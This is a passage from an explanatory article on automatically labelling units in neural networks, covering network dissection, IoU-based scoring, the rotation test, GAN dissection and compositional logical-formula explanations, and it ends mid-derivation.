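# Labelling the units of neural networks, from network dissection to explanations written by language models

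## What does it mean to label a unit in a neural network?

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations, and training on examples sets the numbers in it. Nobody decides what its individual parts should detect, and training produces no description of what they do detect. Some parts respond to things a person can recognise, such as a lamp, a dog's face or the inside of a quotation. Labelling such a part means writing down what it responds to, in a word, a formula or a sentence. Researchers at first did this by eye, but since 2017 they have tried to automate it, first in networks that classify images and later in language models, which continue text.

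### Units and activations

A *unit* is any part of a neural network that gives one number per input position. This number is the unit's *activation*, and the unit "fires" where its activation is high. A single neuron is a unit, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) also counts weighted sums of neurons and the features of sparse autoencoders. These features are entries in a dictionary that a second network, the autoencoder, learns from the first network's activations.

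Most of the image networks in the early work are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces one unit, often called a channel, which has a number for each position of the filter, so its activations form a coarse map of the image. The network in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), for example, ends its convolutional part with 256 units that each give a 6-by-6 grid of numbers. Each number depends on a patch of up to 195 by 195 pixels in an image 227 pixels wide. A high number in the top left cell means that something in that part of the image activated the unit strongly, and the labeller has to work out what it was.

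A language model reads text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a unit inside it gives one activation per token. Some early examples come from networks that read one character at a time. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015) trained such networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux source code, then coloured the text by the activation of single memory cells. One cell's activation was high at the start of each line and fell with every character until the line broke, which makes the cell a counter of line length. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or grew more active as the code's indentation deepened. The quotation cell kept its state for about 230 characters, although training had passed error signals back through only 100.

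People label units partly out of curiosity and partly for practical reasons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) lists what one could do with parts that people understand: monitor a network for the activation of a particular part, change the network's behaviour predictably by changing that part's value, or show that the network used a given property of the data to produce a given output. All of these uses depend on the label being right, since a monitor built on a wrong label would raise the alarm at the wrong times.

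### Labelling by hand

The basic procedure has hardly changed since 2013. A researcher runs a large collection of inputs (the *probing dataset*) through the network, records one unit's activation on each, and sorts the inputs by activation. A person then looks at the highest-ranked inputs, called the unit's *top-activating examples*, and guesses what they share. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* ranks about 10 million image regions this way and shows the top 16 for six of the 256 units, including one for people, one for text and one for red blobs. The method in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) adds a projection back to the pixels, which shows the structure inside each patch that activates the unit. Both methods give the researcher more pictures. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) wrote that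 they wanted automatic labels because such images "themselves must be interpreted".

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) systematically surveyed the units of two networks with the same design. One had learned to classify objects, and the other to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery, without being given the names of any objects. To find which part of a picture activated a unit, they covered the picture with a small patch at about 5,000 positions in turn and noted where the activation changed. They used these changes to estimate the area each unit depends on, then cut the images down to the relevant regions.

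Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then labelled the units. For each unit, a worker saw the 60 image regions that activated it most, named their common theme in free text, marked the images that did not fit, and placed the theme in one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. To catch careless workers, the task also included three images with strongly negative scores, which workers had to mark as misfits before they could submit their answers. In each layer, around 60% of the units got a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images.

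In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, 15 units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each of a different type. The number of units per object correlated more strongly with how often the object was the most useful one for identifying a kind of scene (0.84) than with how often it appears in photographs (0.54). This is decent evidence that the labels captured something real about what the network had learned. However, 115 of the layer's 256 units detected no object.

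Labelling units by hand takes a lot of labour. The five convolutional layers of this small network hold 1,376 units, so even with one worker per unit, people would have to look at more than 80,000 images. The two layers above them add another 8,192 units, and the survey has to be repeated for each new network. The language model GPT-2 has about 307,000 neurons, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum. At 60 passages each, that is over 18 million passages. Sparse autoencoders further increase the number of things to label. Bricken and colleagues extracted as many as 131,072 features from a layer with 512 neurons. Free-text names also have to be made comparable, and Zhou and colleagues matched theirs by hand to the categories of an annotated image collection.

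Expert study of single units takes far more work still. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) mention spending "thousands of hours" with individual neurons, and they give seven separate arguments for labelling one family of units as curve detectors.

### What the label "lamp" can mean

Someone who labels a unit "lamp" may mean that the unit fires on lamps, that it fires on nothing else, or that the network uses it to process information about lamps, for instance when classifying a photograph as a bedroom. People tend to take the label to mean all three, but each claim needs its own evidence.

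The work on curve detectors separates three claims unusually clearly: that a unit fires on curves, that it fires on nothing else, and that the network uses it to detect curves. Olah and colleagues showed the first by drawing artificial curves at many angles. Each unit fired near its expected angle and not for straight lines or sharp corners. The second claim is less certain, and the researchers concede that some rare other stimulus might also activate the units. Activations alone could not establish the third, so they traced the weights into later layers, where detectors for circles and spirals take the curve units as input.

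Evidence that a network relies on an object is easy to mistake for evidence about a particular unit. Zhou and colleagues removed segments from bedroom photographs one at a time, always choosing the segment that mattered least to the classification, until the scene network no longer classified the photograph as a bedroom. The bed was still there in 87% of the cases. This shows that the network relies on beds, but not that it does so through any particular unit that a worker has labelled "bed".

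Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explanation, each approximating a different function. An *input-based* explanation approximates the function from input to activation, which determines how strongly the unit fires for a given picture. An *output-based* explanation approximates the function from activation to output, which determines how the network's answer changes if one changes the unit's activation and leaves the other units alone. Most published labels are input-based, and a label that is right about one function can be wrong about the other.

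### Precision, recall and intersection over union

We can express the two input-based claims as counts. We first choose a threshold so that only the highest activations (say, the top 5%) count as firing. Let A be the set of inputs in the probing dataset on which the unit fires, and C the set of inputs that fit the label. We can then use the label to predict that the unit fires on every input in C and on no others. Three numbers measure how good this prediction is.

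- Precision = |A ∩ C| / |C|. Of the inputs that fit the label, this is the share on which the unit fires.
- Recall = |A ∩ C| / |A|. Of the inputs on which the unit fires, this is the share that fit the label.
- Intersection over union (IoU) = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|. This is the size of the overlap divided by the size of the two sets together.

Precision therefore tests whether the unit fires on lamps, and recall tests whether it fires on nothing else. These terms can be confusing in older papers. Zhou and colleagues treated the unit as the predictor and the theme as the truth, so they used "precision" for the share of top images that fit the theme, which is recall in the sense used here.

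Oikarinen and colleagues use a toy example to show how much the choice matters. The probing dataset has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An invented unit fires on pets, which are the first three pictures. Four candidate labels score as follows.

| Label | Pictures that fit it | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
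| cat | 1 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| animal | 6 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

By recall alone, "animal" is as good a label as "pet". Every picture that activates the unit shows an animal, and recall doesn't count the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which don't activate it. Any label broad enough to cover all the activating pictures, such as "living thing" or even "picture", also gets a perfect score. Precision has the opposite problem. It is 1 for any label that applies only to activating pictures, so "cat" gets a perfect score although it misses two thirds of them. IoU counts both kinds of error in its denominator, and only "pet" scores 1.

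This matters for the hand-labelling studies because a rater who sees only top-activating examples can measure only recall. If all sixty examples show cars, the unit might respond to cars, to vehicles in general, or only to red cars photographed from the side, and the label "car" would get a perfect score in each case. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) illustrates the same problem with a picture of a bird on a branch. If the picture excites a unit, one can't tell from it whether the bird or the branch is responsible. Finding out would require pictures of branches without birds, and the top examples may not include any.

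The label still depends on the dataset under IoU, even when the unit stays the same. Without the three wild animals in the toy collection, "animal" would tie with "pet" at a perfect 1. With ten more wild animals, "animal" would fall to 3/16. IoU is sensitive to both errors, though. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 of the measures in use and found that many are not sensitive to both.

### Units that respond to several things

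Each unit so far has had one correct label, but many real units have none, or at least no short one. A *polysemantic* unit responds to several unrelated things. One of the six units shown in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, an early example, fires on both dog faces and arrays of dots. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they checked that it was not responding to some subtle feature that cats and cars share. In a small language model, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Polysemantic units may well be the usual case in language models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that Geva and colleagues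 (2020) found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

A common explanation for neurons that respond to several features is *superposition*: the network represents more features than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over several neurons. Bricken and colleagues argue that a shortage of neurons is not necessary. In their example, a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and the text has four equally frequent features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model gets that token right and must guess among three the rest of the time, for an average loss (the error that training reduces) of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that responds to two features.

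A polysemantic unit responds to any of several concepts, so a label that names only one of them is too narrow. If the four kinds of text each made up a quarter of the language-model neuron's firing, the label "Korean text" could have perfect precision but a recall of 0.25. A labeller might never notice such a problem, because researchers often look at only the nine images that excite a unit most. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* warns that all nine may show just one of the things the unit responds to. A label naming only that thing would have perfect recall on those nine images, even though it missed the unit's other concepts.

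### The methods since 2017

The automatic methods came in this order:

- 2017: Bau and colleagues publish network dissection, which picks a name for each unit from a fixed list of visual concepts.
- 2020: Mu and Andreas join such concepts into logical formulas.
- 2022: Hernandez and colleagues replace the list with generated descriptions in ordinary language.
- 2023: Bills and colleagues at OpenAI have the language model GPT-4 write explanations for the neurons of GPT-2 and score them.
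- September and October 2023: *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* carry automatic explanation over from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders.

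## How does network dissection name a unit?

Network dissection labels a unit by comparing two sets of pixels, instead of having a person look at the examples that activate the unit most. Bau and colleagues gathered images in which people had already marked the pixels belonging to concepts such as lamps, dogs and wooden surfaces. They ran these images through a network, marked the pixels where a unit fired, and labelled the unit with the concept whose pixels overlapped most with those. This treats each unit as if it were performing segmentation, the task of outlining one kind of thing in an image. The network needs no further training.

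### The Broden dataset

Bau and colleagues called their probing dataset Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled". They built it by merging five collections of annotated images: ADE, OpenSurfaces, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part and the Describable Textures Dataset. The concepts labelled in Broden fall into six categories.

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
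| Scene | 468 | 38 | ADE |
| Object | 584 | 491 | ADE, Pascal-Context |
| Part | 234 | 854 | ADE, Pascal-Part |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | OpenSurfaces |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Describable Textures |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | generated by a program |

The researchers give the total as 1,197 concepts. The six counts add up to 1,376, and they don't explain the difference.

Most of the annotations mark individual pixels, but a scene or texture label covers the whole image. One pixel can have several labels. A black pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part counts as "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. To make the five collections compatible, Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, dropped words for position such as "left", and excluded 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for a car. They kept only concepts with at least ten images.

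### From activations to a label

The procedure for one unit, k, has five steps.

1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every Broden image.
2. Set a threshold T that only 0.5% of these activations exceed. In a layer whose maps have 14 by 14 positions, that is about one position per image on average, though a selective unit will have many in some images and none in others. Each unit gets its own threshold, so it doesn't matter whether its activations are large or small overall.
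3. Enlarge the unit's coarse activation map to the size of the annotated image, using bilinear interpolation to fill in the values between neighbouring positions. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T. Call this set of pixels M(x) for image x.
4. For each concept c, take the set L(x) of pixels that have this label, and calculate the IoU over the dataset.
5. Pick the concept with the highest IoU. If its IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept.

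The score in step 4 is

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

Both sums run over only the images that have at least one label in the same category as c, because the five collections annotate different things. A photograph from the texture collection might show a lamp that nobody marked, and without this restriction, a lamp unit that correctly fired on it would get a lower score.

The cut-off of 0.04 is a convention and is low in absolute terms. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change how many units count as detectors but leave the ranking of networks the same. The 0.5% threshold also affects the result, since looser thresholds favour general labels such as colours.

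### A worked example

Suppose the dataset has only four images of 10,000 pixels each. The unit then fires on 0.5% of 40,000 pixels, or about 200. Its overlap with the concept "lamp" might look like this:

| Image | Lamp pixels | Pixels where the unit fires | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 400 | 120 | 100 |
| Living room | 300 | 50 | 40 |
| Street | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Bathroom | 200 | 0 | 0 |
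| Total | 900 | 200 | 140 |

The union has 900 + 200 − 140 = 960 pixels, so the IoU is 140/960, or about 0.15. Lamps account for 140 of the 200 pixels where the unit fires, or 70%. But the unit covers only 140 of the 900 lamp pixels, or 16%, because it misses the bathroom lamp and covers only a small part of the other two. A unit can therefore have a low IoU even when most of the pixels where it fires belong to the concept.

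Now suppose that 2,500 pixels in the four images are yellow and that the unit fires on 130 of them. The IoU for "yellow" is 130/(2,500 + 200 − 130), or about 0.05, which is also above the cut-off, so the unit would qualify as a detector of both lamps and yellow. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that one unit can detect several concepts, but they keep only the best match, so they count this one as a "lamp" unit.

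### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues tested their labels on the scene network whose units Zhou, Khosla and colleagues had labelled by hand in 2014. The network, an AlexNet, has five convolutional layers, named conv1 to conv5. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account, describes the test in detail. Three people had each written a short phrase for every unit, and the researchers used the most common phrase, or the one its writer was most confident about if all three differed. New raters then judged whether this phrase was valid. The researchers counted a unit as interpretable if its phrase passed, and excluded the rest from the test.

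For each remaining unit, raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted. They voted on whether a given word or phrase described most of these regions, without knowing whether it came from a person or from network dissection.

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
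| Human labels judged descriptive | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network dissection labels judged descriptive | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

At conv5 the automatic labels come fairly close to the human ones, but the percentages apply only to interpretable units. At that layer, 71% of the 194 interpretable units is about 138 units, or 54% of the layer. The same calculation at conv1 gives about 21 of 96 units.

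Bau and colleagues attribute the much wider gap at conv1 to the vocabulary, because Broden's colours and textures provide good labels for only a minority of the units there. People who could describe units freely wrote "horizontal lines" for one unit in conv4, but the closest match that dissection found was "crosswalk". For another unit in that layer, people wrote "windows" and the algorithm chose "chequered".

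The breakdown by Zhou and colleagues supports this explanation. People described 55 of the 57 interpretable units at conv1 as detectors of colours or textures, and 114 of the 194 at conv5 as object detectors. Dissection also labelled textures poorly at conv5, where raters accepted 39% of the automatic labels for texture units and 96% of the human ones. However, the different mix of units accounts for only part of the drop. If dissection had labelled each kind of unit at conv1 as well as it did at conv5, its score at conv1 would have been about 58%, which is 21 points higher than it was. Those 21 points come from worse labels for the same kind of unit. For example, raters accepted only 44% of the labels for colour units at conv1.

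The raters saw only the examples that activated each unit most strongly, as in the labelling by hand, so they could not judge how well a label fits the unit's other activations.

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, tested network dissection without human judgement by using units whose right label is known. The last layer of a classifier has one unit per class, so the unit for "kitchen" should get the label "kitchen". They took a network with 365 scene classes, 267 of which have names that also occur in Broden. Network dissection gave exactly the right name to 117 of these 267 units (43.82%), which is not a great result given that the right answer was always on the list. Some of the errors may be near misses, since only the exact name counted, and Broden has few images per scene. Oikarinen and Weng were also presenting a competing method, which scored 58.05%, but they point out that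 the task favours network dissection because the scene classes overlap so much with Broden.

### The rotation test

Network dissection assumes that single units are the right things to label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had given a reason to doubt this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Using several methods of analysis, they found no difference between individual high-level units and random linear combinations of units (weighted sums with random weights), and suggested that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole. If so, a unit labelled "lamp" isn't special, because any random mixture of units would also have yielded some label.

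Bau and colleagues tested this. At each image position, the 256 units of conv5 produce a list of 256 numbers, f(x). They multiplied this list by a random rotation matrix Q, which gives 256 new numbers, each a weighted sum of all the old ones. They ran network dissection on the new numbers as if they were units. If Szegedy and colleagues were right, the rotated layer should contain roughly as many concepts as the original, though different ones.

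A rotation loses no information. If g is the rest of the network, one can undo the rotation first and get the same answer as before:

g(QᵀQ f(x)) = g(f(x))

So the rotated network classifies images exactly as well as the original, but the number of *unique detectors*, the different concepts that match at least one unit, fell by 80%. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, and the number fell further with larger rotations.

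Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one for scenes and one for objects, and found a clear drop in both. They also retrained the layers above to check that a network can learn from the rotated numbers, and accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

The researchers concluded that training aligns concepts with individual units, although the network could do its task equally well without this alignment. This is a good reason to label units rather than random directions, but it doesn't show that units are the best choice, because the test didn't include carefully chosen directions. About a fifth of the unique detectors also remained after the rotation, so being able to name a direction is weak evidence that it has a special role in the network.

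Among the rotated units, the best head detector had top-activating images that looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best original unit. Someone who looked only at the top images might well have thought the two units equally good, which may help explain why others had reached the opposite conclusion.

### Comparing networks

Since the procedure is automatic, Bau and colleagues could apply it to many networks and compare the number of unique detectors in each one's last convolutional layer. Oikarinen and Weng, however, needed more than four hours to label five layers of one large network, ResNet-50, with it.

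Deeper designs generally had more unique detectors. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and DenseNet came second when Zhou and colleagues added it. They acknowledge that this measure may favour large networks, because a layer with more units has more chances to match something. Dividing by the number of units puts VGG first. Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units produced many more unique detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few.

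Networks trained to classify scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained to classify objects in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs. Bau and colleagues attribute this to scenes consisting of many objects, which makes object detectors useful for recognising them. The choice of probing dataset could also contribute. Much of Broden comes from ADE, a collection of scenes, and Broden lacks the names of many ImageNet classes, so a unit that detects a particular breed of dog would have no matching label.

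The training task affects the kinds of detectors a network has as well as the number. Bau and colleagues examined networks trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from images or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its inputs contained no colour.

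Bau and colleagues also varied the training procedure. Three networks that started from different random weights ended up with similar numbers of detectors. A network trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer, substantially reduced the number of unique detectors, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easy for the network to rotate its activations during training, with an effect like that of the random rotation. They call this an intuition and didn't test it separately.

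Zhou and colleagues also used the labels to follow units over time. One unit detected roads early in training and cars later. When they retrained an object classifier on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept their label. The other 117 changed, including two dog detectors that became detectors of horses and cows. Of these 117, 47 still responded to a similar shape and 31 to a similar texture, so the old and new labels often had something visual in common.

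### Concepts missing from the list

Network dissection can't find a concept that is absent from Broden, as Bau and colleagues state. A unit that responds perfectly to such a concept gets a low score and looks uninterpretable. Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example. They also mention units that are more specific than Broden's labels. A unit for the legs of wooden stools would overlap only slightly with "chair" and might fall below the cut-off.

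In other cases the unit gets a label that is too narrow. Bau and colleagues show a unit in GoogLeNet that fires on both horses and dogs, and another that fires on both white ellipsoids and jets. The method gives each a single name from the list. It also considers units one at a time, so it will miss a concept that several units represent together.

The obvious remedy is a longer list of concepts, and Bau and colleagues planned to extend Broden. This takes a lot of work, because someone has to mark the pixels that show each new concept in a set of images.

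### Replacing human masks with a segmentation model

The need for annotated images became a more basic obstacle when the researchers turned to networks that generate pictures, because a newly generated picture has no annotations. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) used a segmentation model, a separate network trained on annotated scenes to mark objects in new images. They compared each unit with this model's output instead of with human annotations.

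"GAN Dissection" checked the labels for 512 units in a network that generates images of living rooms. For 201 of these units, at least half of the human annotators chose the same word. The automatic method found a confident label for 154 of the 201, and most raters judged 149 of these labels accurate. Those 149 are 74% of the units people could name, close to the 71% at conv5 in the original test.

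The failures had two causes. The method produced no confident label for 47 units, sometimes because the concept was missing from the model's list. One such unit responds to the white bars above and below a widescreen picture. In the other five failures, the algorithm's label and the raters' judgement differed because they were based on different images. In one case, the annotators saw the top 20 images and wrote "sofa", while the algorithm counted activations in 1,000 images and chose "ceiling". The raters marked "ceiling" as wrong, but it describes more of the unit's activations.

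Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied the same idea to the classifier VGG-16, and also removed units to see what the network could no longer do. They widened the threshold from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 1%, and kept the cut-off at 0.04. The probing dataset no longer needed annotations, so they could use ordinary photographs from the scene collection Places365. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* adapts network dissection to describe the responses of voxels, small volumes of brain tissue in a scan.

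The new list has 1,825 concepts, but it isn't really broader than Broden's. About 1,340 of the 1,825 are the top, bottom, left and right halves of 335 object classes, which the researchers counted as parts. The new list has fewer object classes than Broden's 584, and it has no scenes or textures.

In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the 512 units matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit got the label "airplane" with an IoU of only 0.09. To test this label on other images, Bau and colleagues used the unit's peak activation to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes from all its other classes. This method was right 85.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So a unit with a low IoU can still be a fairly good detector of the thing it is named after.

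The segmentation model makes many mistakes. Its mean IoU against human annotations is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A unit may therefore score low because the model is wrong, or high because the unit and the model make the same mistake. The problem gets worse with images unlike those the model was trained on. The 2018 method labelled some units in an older generator of bedroom images "sky", "ground" and "building" because the generated images were distorted. These labels disappeared once the researchers excluded the units that activated on unrealistic images.

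## What do logical formulas add to a single concept name?

Network dissection gives every unit one name, even a GoogLeNet unit that fires on both horses and dogs. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) kept the annotated images and the IoU score but allowed the label to be a logical formula, such as "horse OR dog". A formula can cover several things that a unit responds to, or narrow a concept that is too broad. Allowing formulas also gives the search far more labels to choose from, so the scores would go up even if the formulas were no better descriptions.

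### Joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

In an annotated dataset, a concept is a set of pixels, so logical operators can combine concepts. "Lamp OR candle" means every pixel with either label, "lamp AND yellow" means every pixel with both, and "lamp AND NOT yellow" means every lamp pixel that isn't yellow. The IoU then measures how much the pixels where the unit fires overlap with the formula's pixels instead of a single concept's.

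The invented unit from the worked example of network dissection fires on 200 pixels, 140 of which show lamps. Suppose that 250 of the 900 lamp pixels are yellow and that the unit fires on 120 of those 250. Suppose also that 60 other pixels show a candle and that the unit fires on 40 of them.

| Label | Pixels that fit it | Firing pixels covered | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
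| lamp | 900 | 140 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| lamp OR candle | 960 | 180 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| lamp AND yellow | 250 | 120 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| (lamp AND yellow) OR candle | 310 | 160 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.46 |

Adding a concept with OR can't lower recall, and adding one with AND can't raise it. Either operator can raise the IoU, and the best label here uses both.

### Beam search

Mu and Andreas worked with 1,105 concepts from the ADE images in Broden: scenes, objects, parts and colours. There are about 12 billion ways to chain three of these concepts together, and although many of them are equivalent, that is far too many to test. They therefore used *beam search*, which keeps only a few promising candidates at each step:

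1. Calculate the IoU of every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with every other concept, using each operator, and calculate the IoU of the results.
3. Keep the ten best new formulas and extend them again, until they reach a maximum length.

The length of a formula is the number of concepts in it. *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate textual labels, points out that the researcher has to choose the maximum length beforehand. With a maximum of one, the method is the same as network dissection.

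### The units of a scene classifier

Mu and Andreas labelled the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes. As in network dissection, they counted a unit as firing when its activation was in the top 0.5% of its values.

The best single name for unit 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts reaches 0.12 and one of ten reaches 0.17. The ten-concept formula lists eight places, including bullrings, tennis courts and baseball fields, and excludes football fields and railings. Mu and Andreas conclude that the unit detects sports fields in general, apart from football fields. The formula corrects a misleading label, because someone who read only "bullring" would not expect the unit to fire on tennis courts.

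Across the layer, the mean IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 for single names to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Allowing more than ten concepts added little. In Mu and Andreas's unselected list of 40 units, about two thirds of the average rise came from the first two added concepts.

They then looked at a random sample of 128 units together with their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 88 of them (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 40 (31%) were polysemantic. The 88 were a mixed group:

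- For 50 units, the words in the formula were related, such as several kinds of tower.
- For 28 units, the images had something visible in common but the words did not.
- Ten units responded to a narrower version of an annotated concept. One of them fires on water that isn't blue, with the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

### A detector of vertical rails

One of the 28 units has the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Its images all contain vertical rails. Broden has no annotation for rails, so the search combined objects that tend to have them. Without the images, the formula makes the unit look polysemantic.

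The formula is more informative than "cradle" alone, but it is still a poor label. Taken literally, it implies that the unit fires on the whole side of a bus but not on a garden fence. A person has to look at the pictures to get from the formula to "vertical rails", and automatic labelling was supposed to replace that kind of work. The IoU also measures only how well the formula fits the unit. Nobody measured the fit of "vertical rails", because that would have required images with the rails marked.

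In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) let the user type in any list of concepts, which a segmentation model that accepts free text then marks in the images. The search for formulas runs as before. In one example, a unit seemed to respond to shop windows, but the concept list had no such entry, and the best match was "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. After the researchers added the missing concept, the search included it in the formula and the IoU rose. A wrong guess does little harm because the search leaves out any added concept that doesn't match the unit.

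For a scene classifier, the machine-made masks gave formulas with about the same IoU as human annotations, but only 56% of the labels matched for the highest range of activations. Some mismatches are minor, such as "CD player" against "video player". Others come from errors of the segmentation model, which often marked vertical tanks as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 people to rate the formulas from 1 to 5. Formulas from both sources scored 3.53 on whether the concepts appeared in the regions where the unit fired. La Rosa and Gilpin add that segmentation models still handle visual patterns badly, so a concept like "rails" may remain hard to segment even when the user can type it.

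### Formulas over words

Mu and Andreas applied the same method to a language task, natural language inference. The network takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Their network had learned from 570,000 sentence pairs, and they studied the 1,024 units in its last hidden layer. Each unit gives one activation for a whole sentence pair. The probing dataset contained another 10,000 pairs.

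This time no one had to label the data by hand, because a program can check every concept. The concepts were the 2,000 most common words and the parts of speech, each counted separately for the premise and the hypothesis. Four more concepts recorded whether the two sentences shared more than 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of their words. Mu and Andreas added an operator called NEIGHBORS, which replaces a word with an OR over the five words closest to it in a standard table of word similarities. For example, a formula can use NEIGHBORS(couch) to cover words related to couches without listing each one.

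Many units followed simple rules about words. One fires mainly when the premise contains "man" and the hypothesis doesn't. Others fire when the hypothesis contains "nobody", or verbs such as "sitting" and "sleeping", and make the network more likely to answer "contradiction". Such rules often work on this dataset because the people who wrote the contradicting sentences tended to use the same few words, but they are not a sound way to decide whether two sentences contradict each other.

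A language unit with an IoU of 0.5 isn't necessarily better understood than an image unit with 0.1, because the language unit may fire far more often. In this experiment, a unit counted as firing whenever its activation was above zero, and some units are above zero for a large share of the sentence pairs. If a unit fires on 60% of all inputs, a label that fits every input gets an IoU of 0.6. For an image unit that fires on 0.5% of pixels, the same label would get 0.005. One of the highest IoUs that Mu and Andreas print, 0.586, belongs to a unit they describe as "unclear". Its formula requires a noun in the premise and the absence of "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the hypothesis, which is presumably true of most sentence pairs.

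### Are well-explained units good for accuracy?

For each unit, Mu and Andreas measured how often the whole network correctly classified the inputs on which the unit fired. In the scene classifier, this accuracy tended to be higher for units with a higher IoU (a correlation of 0.31), but in the language network it tended to be lower (−0.60).

Their explanation is that the two lists of concepts differ in how useful they are for the task. People annotated objects and parts because these matter for recognising scenes, so a unit that closely matches "bed" legitimately helps to identify bedrooms. For sentence pairs, the right answer depends on how the two sentences relate, which a formula over single words can't express. If such a formula matches a unit well, the unit is probably using a shortcut, and the network makes more mistakes when that unit is active.

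The effect of formula length fits this account. In vision, the correlation grew stronger as the formulas became longer and matched the units better. In language, the negative correlation was clearest with short formulas, which can capture only very crude rules.

I would not put much weight on the positive result for vision, since a correlation of 0.31 means that IoU accounts for only about 10% of the variation in accuracy. Neither correlation shows that the units cause the correct or wrong answers, although Mu and Andreas also used some formulas to construct inputs that changed the network's prediction. The difference in sign is more useful, because it shows that a high IoU isn't a reliable indicator of a good unit in general. Its meaning depends on which concepts were on the list.

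### What does the higher IoU prove?

A single concept is also a formula of length one, so allowing longer formulas can't lower the best attainable IoU, and some increase was almost certain. Mu and Andreas report that the rise from 0.059 to 0.099 is statistically significant, but this only rules out the hypothesis that formulas make no difference, which was never plausible. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) extended the method to lower ranges of activation in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, and they say that longer formulas can raise the IoU artificially.

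We can work out how easy it is to gain. Let I be the number of firing pixels that a formula covers and U the size of its union with the unit's firing, so that the IoU is I/U. Now add a concept with OR that brings in *a* more firing pixels and *b* pixels on which the unit doesn't fire. The firing pixels were already part of the union, so the new score is

(I + a) / (U + b)

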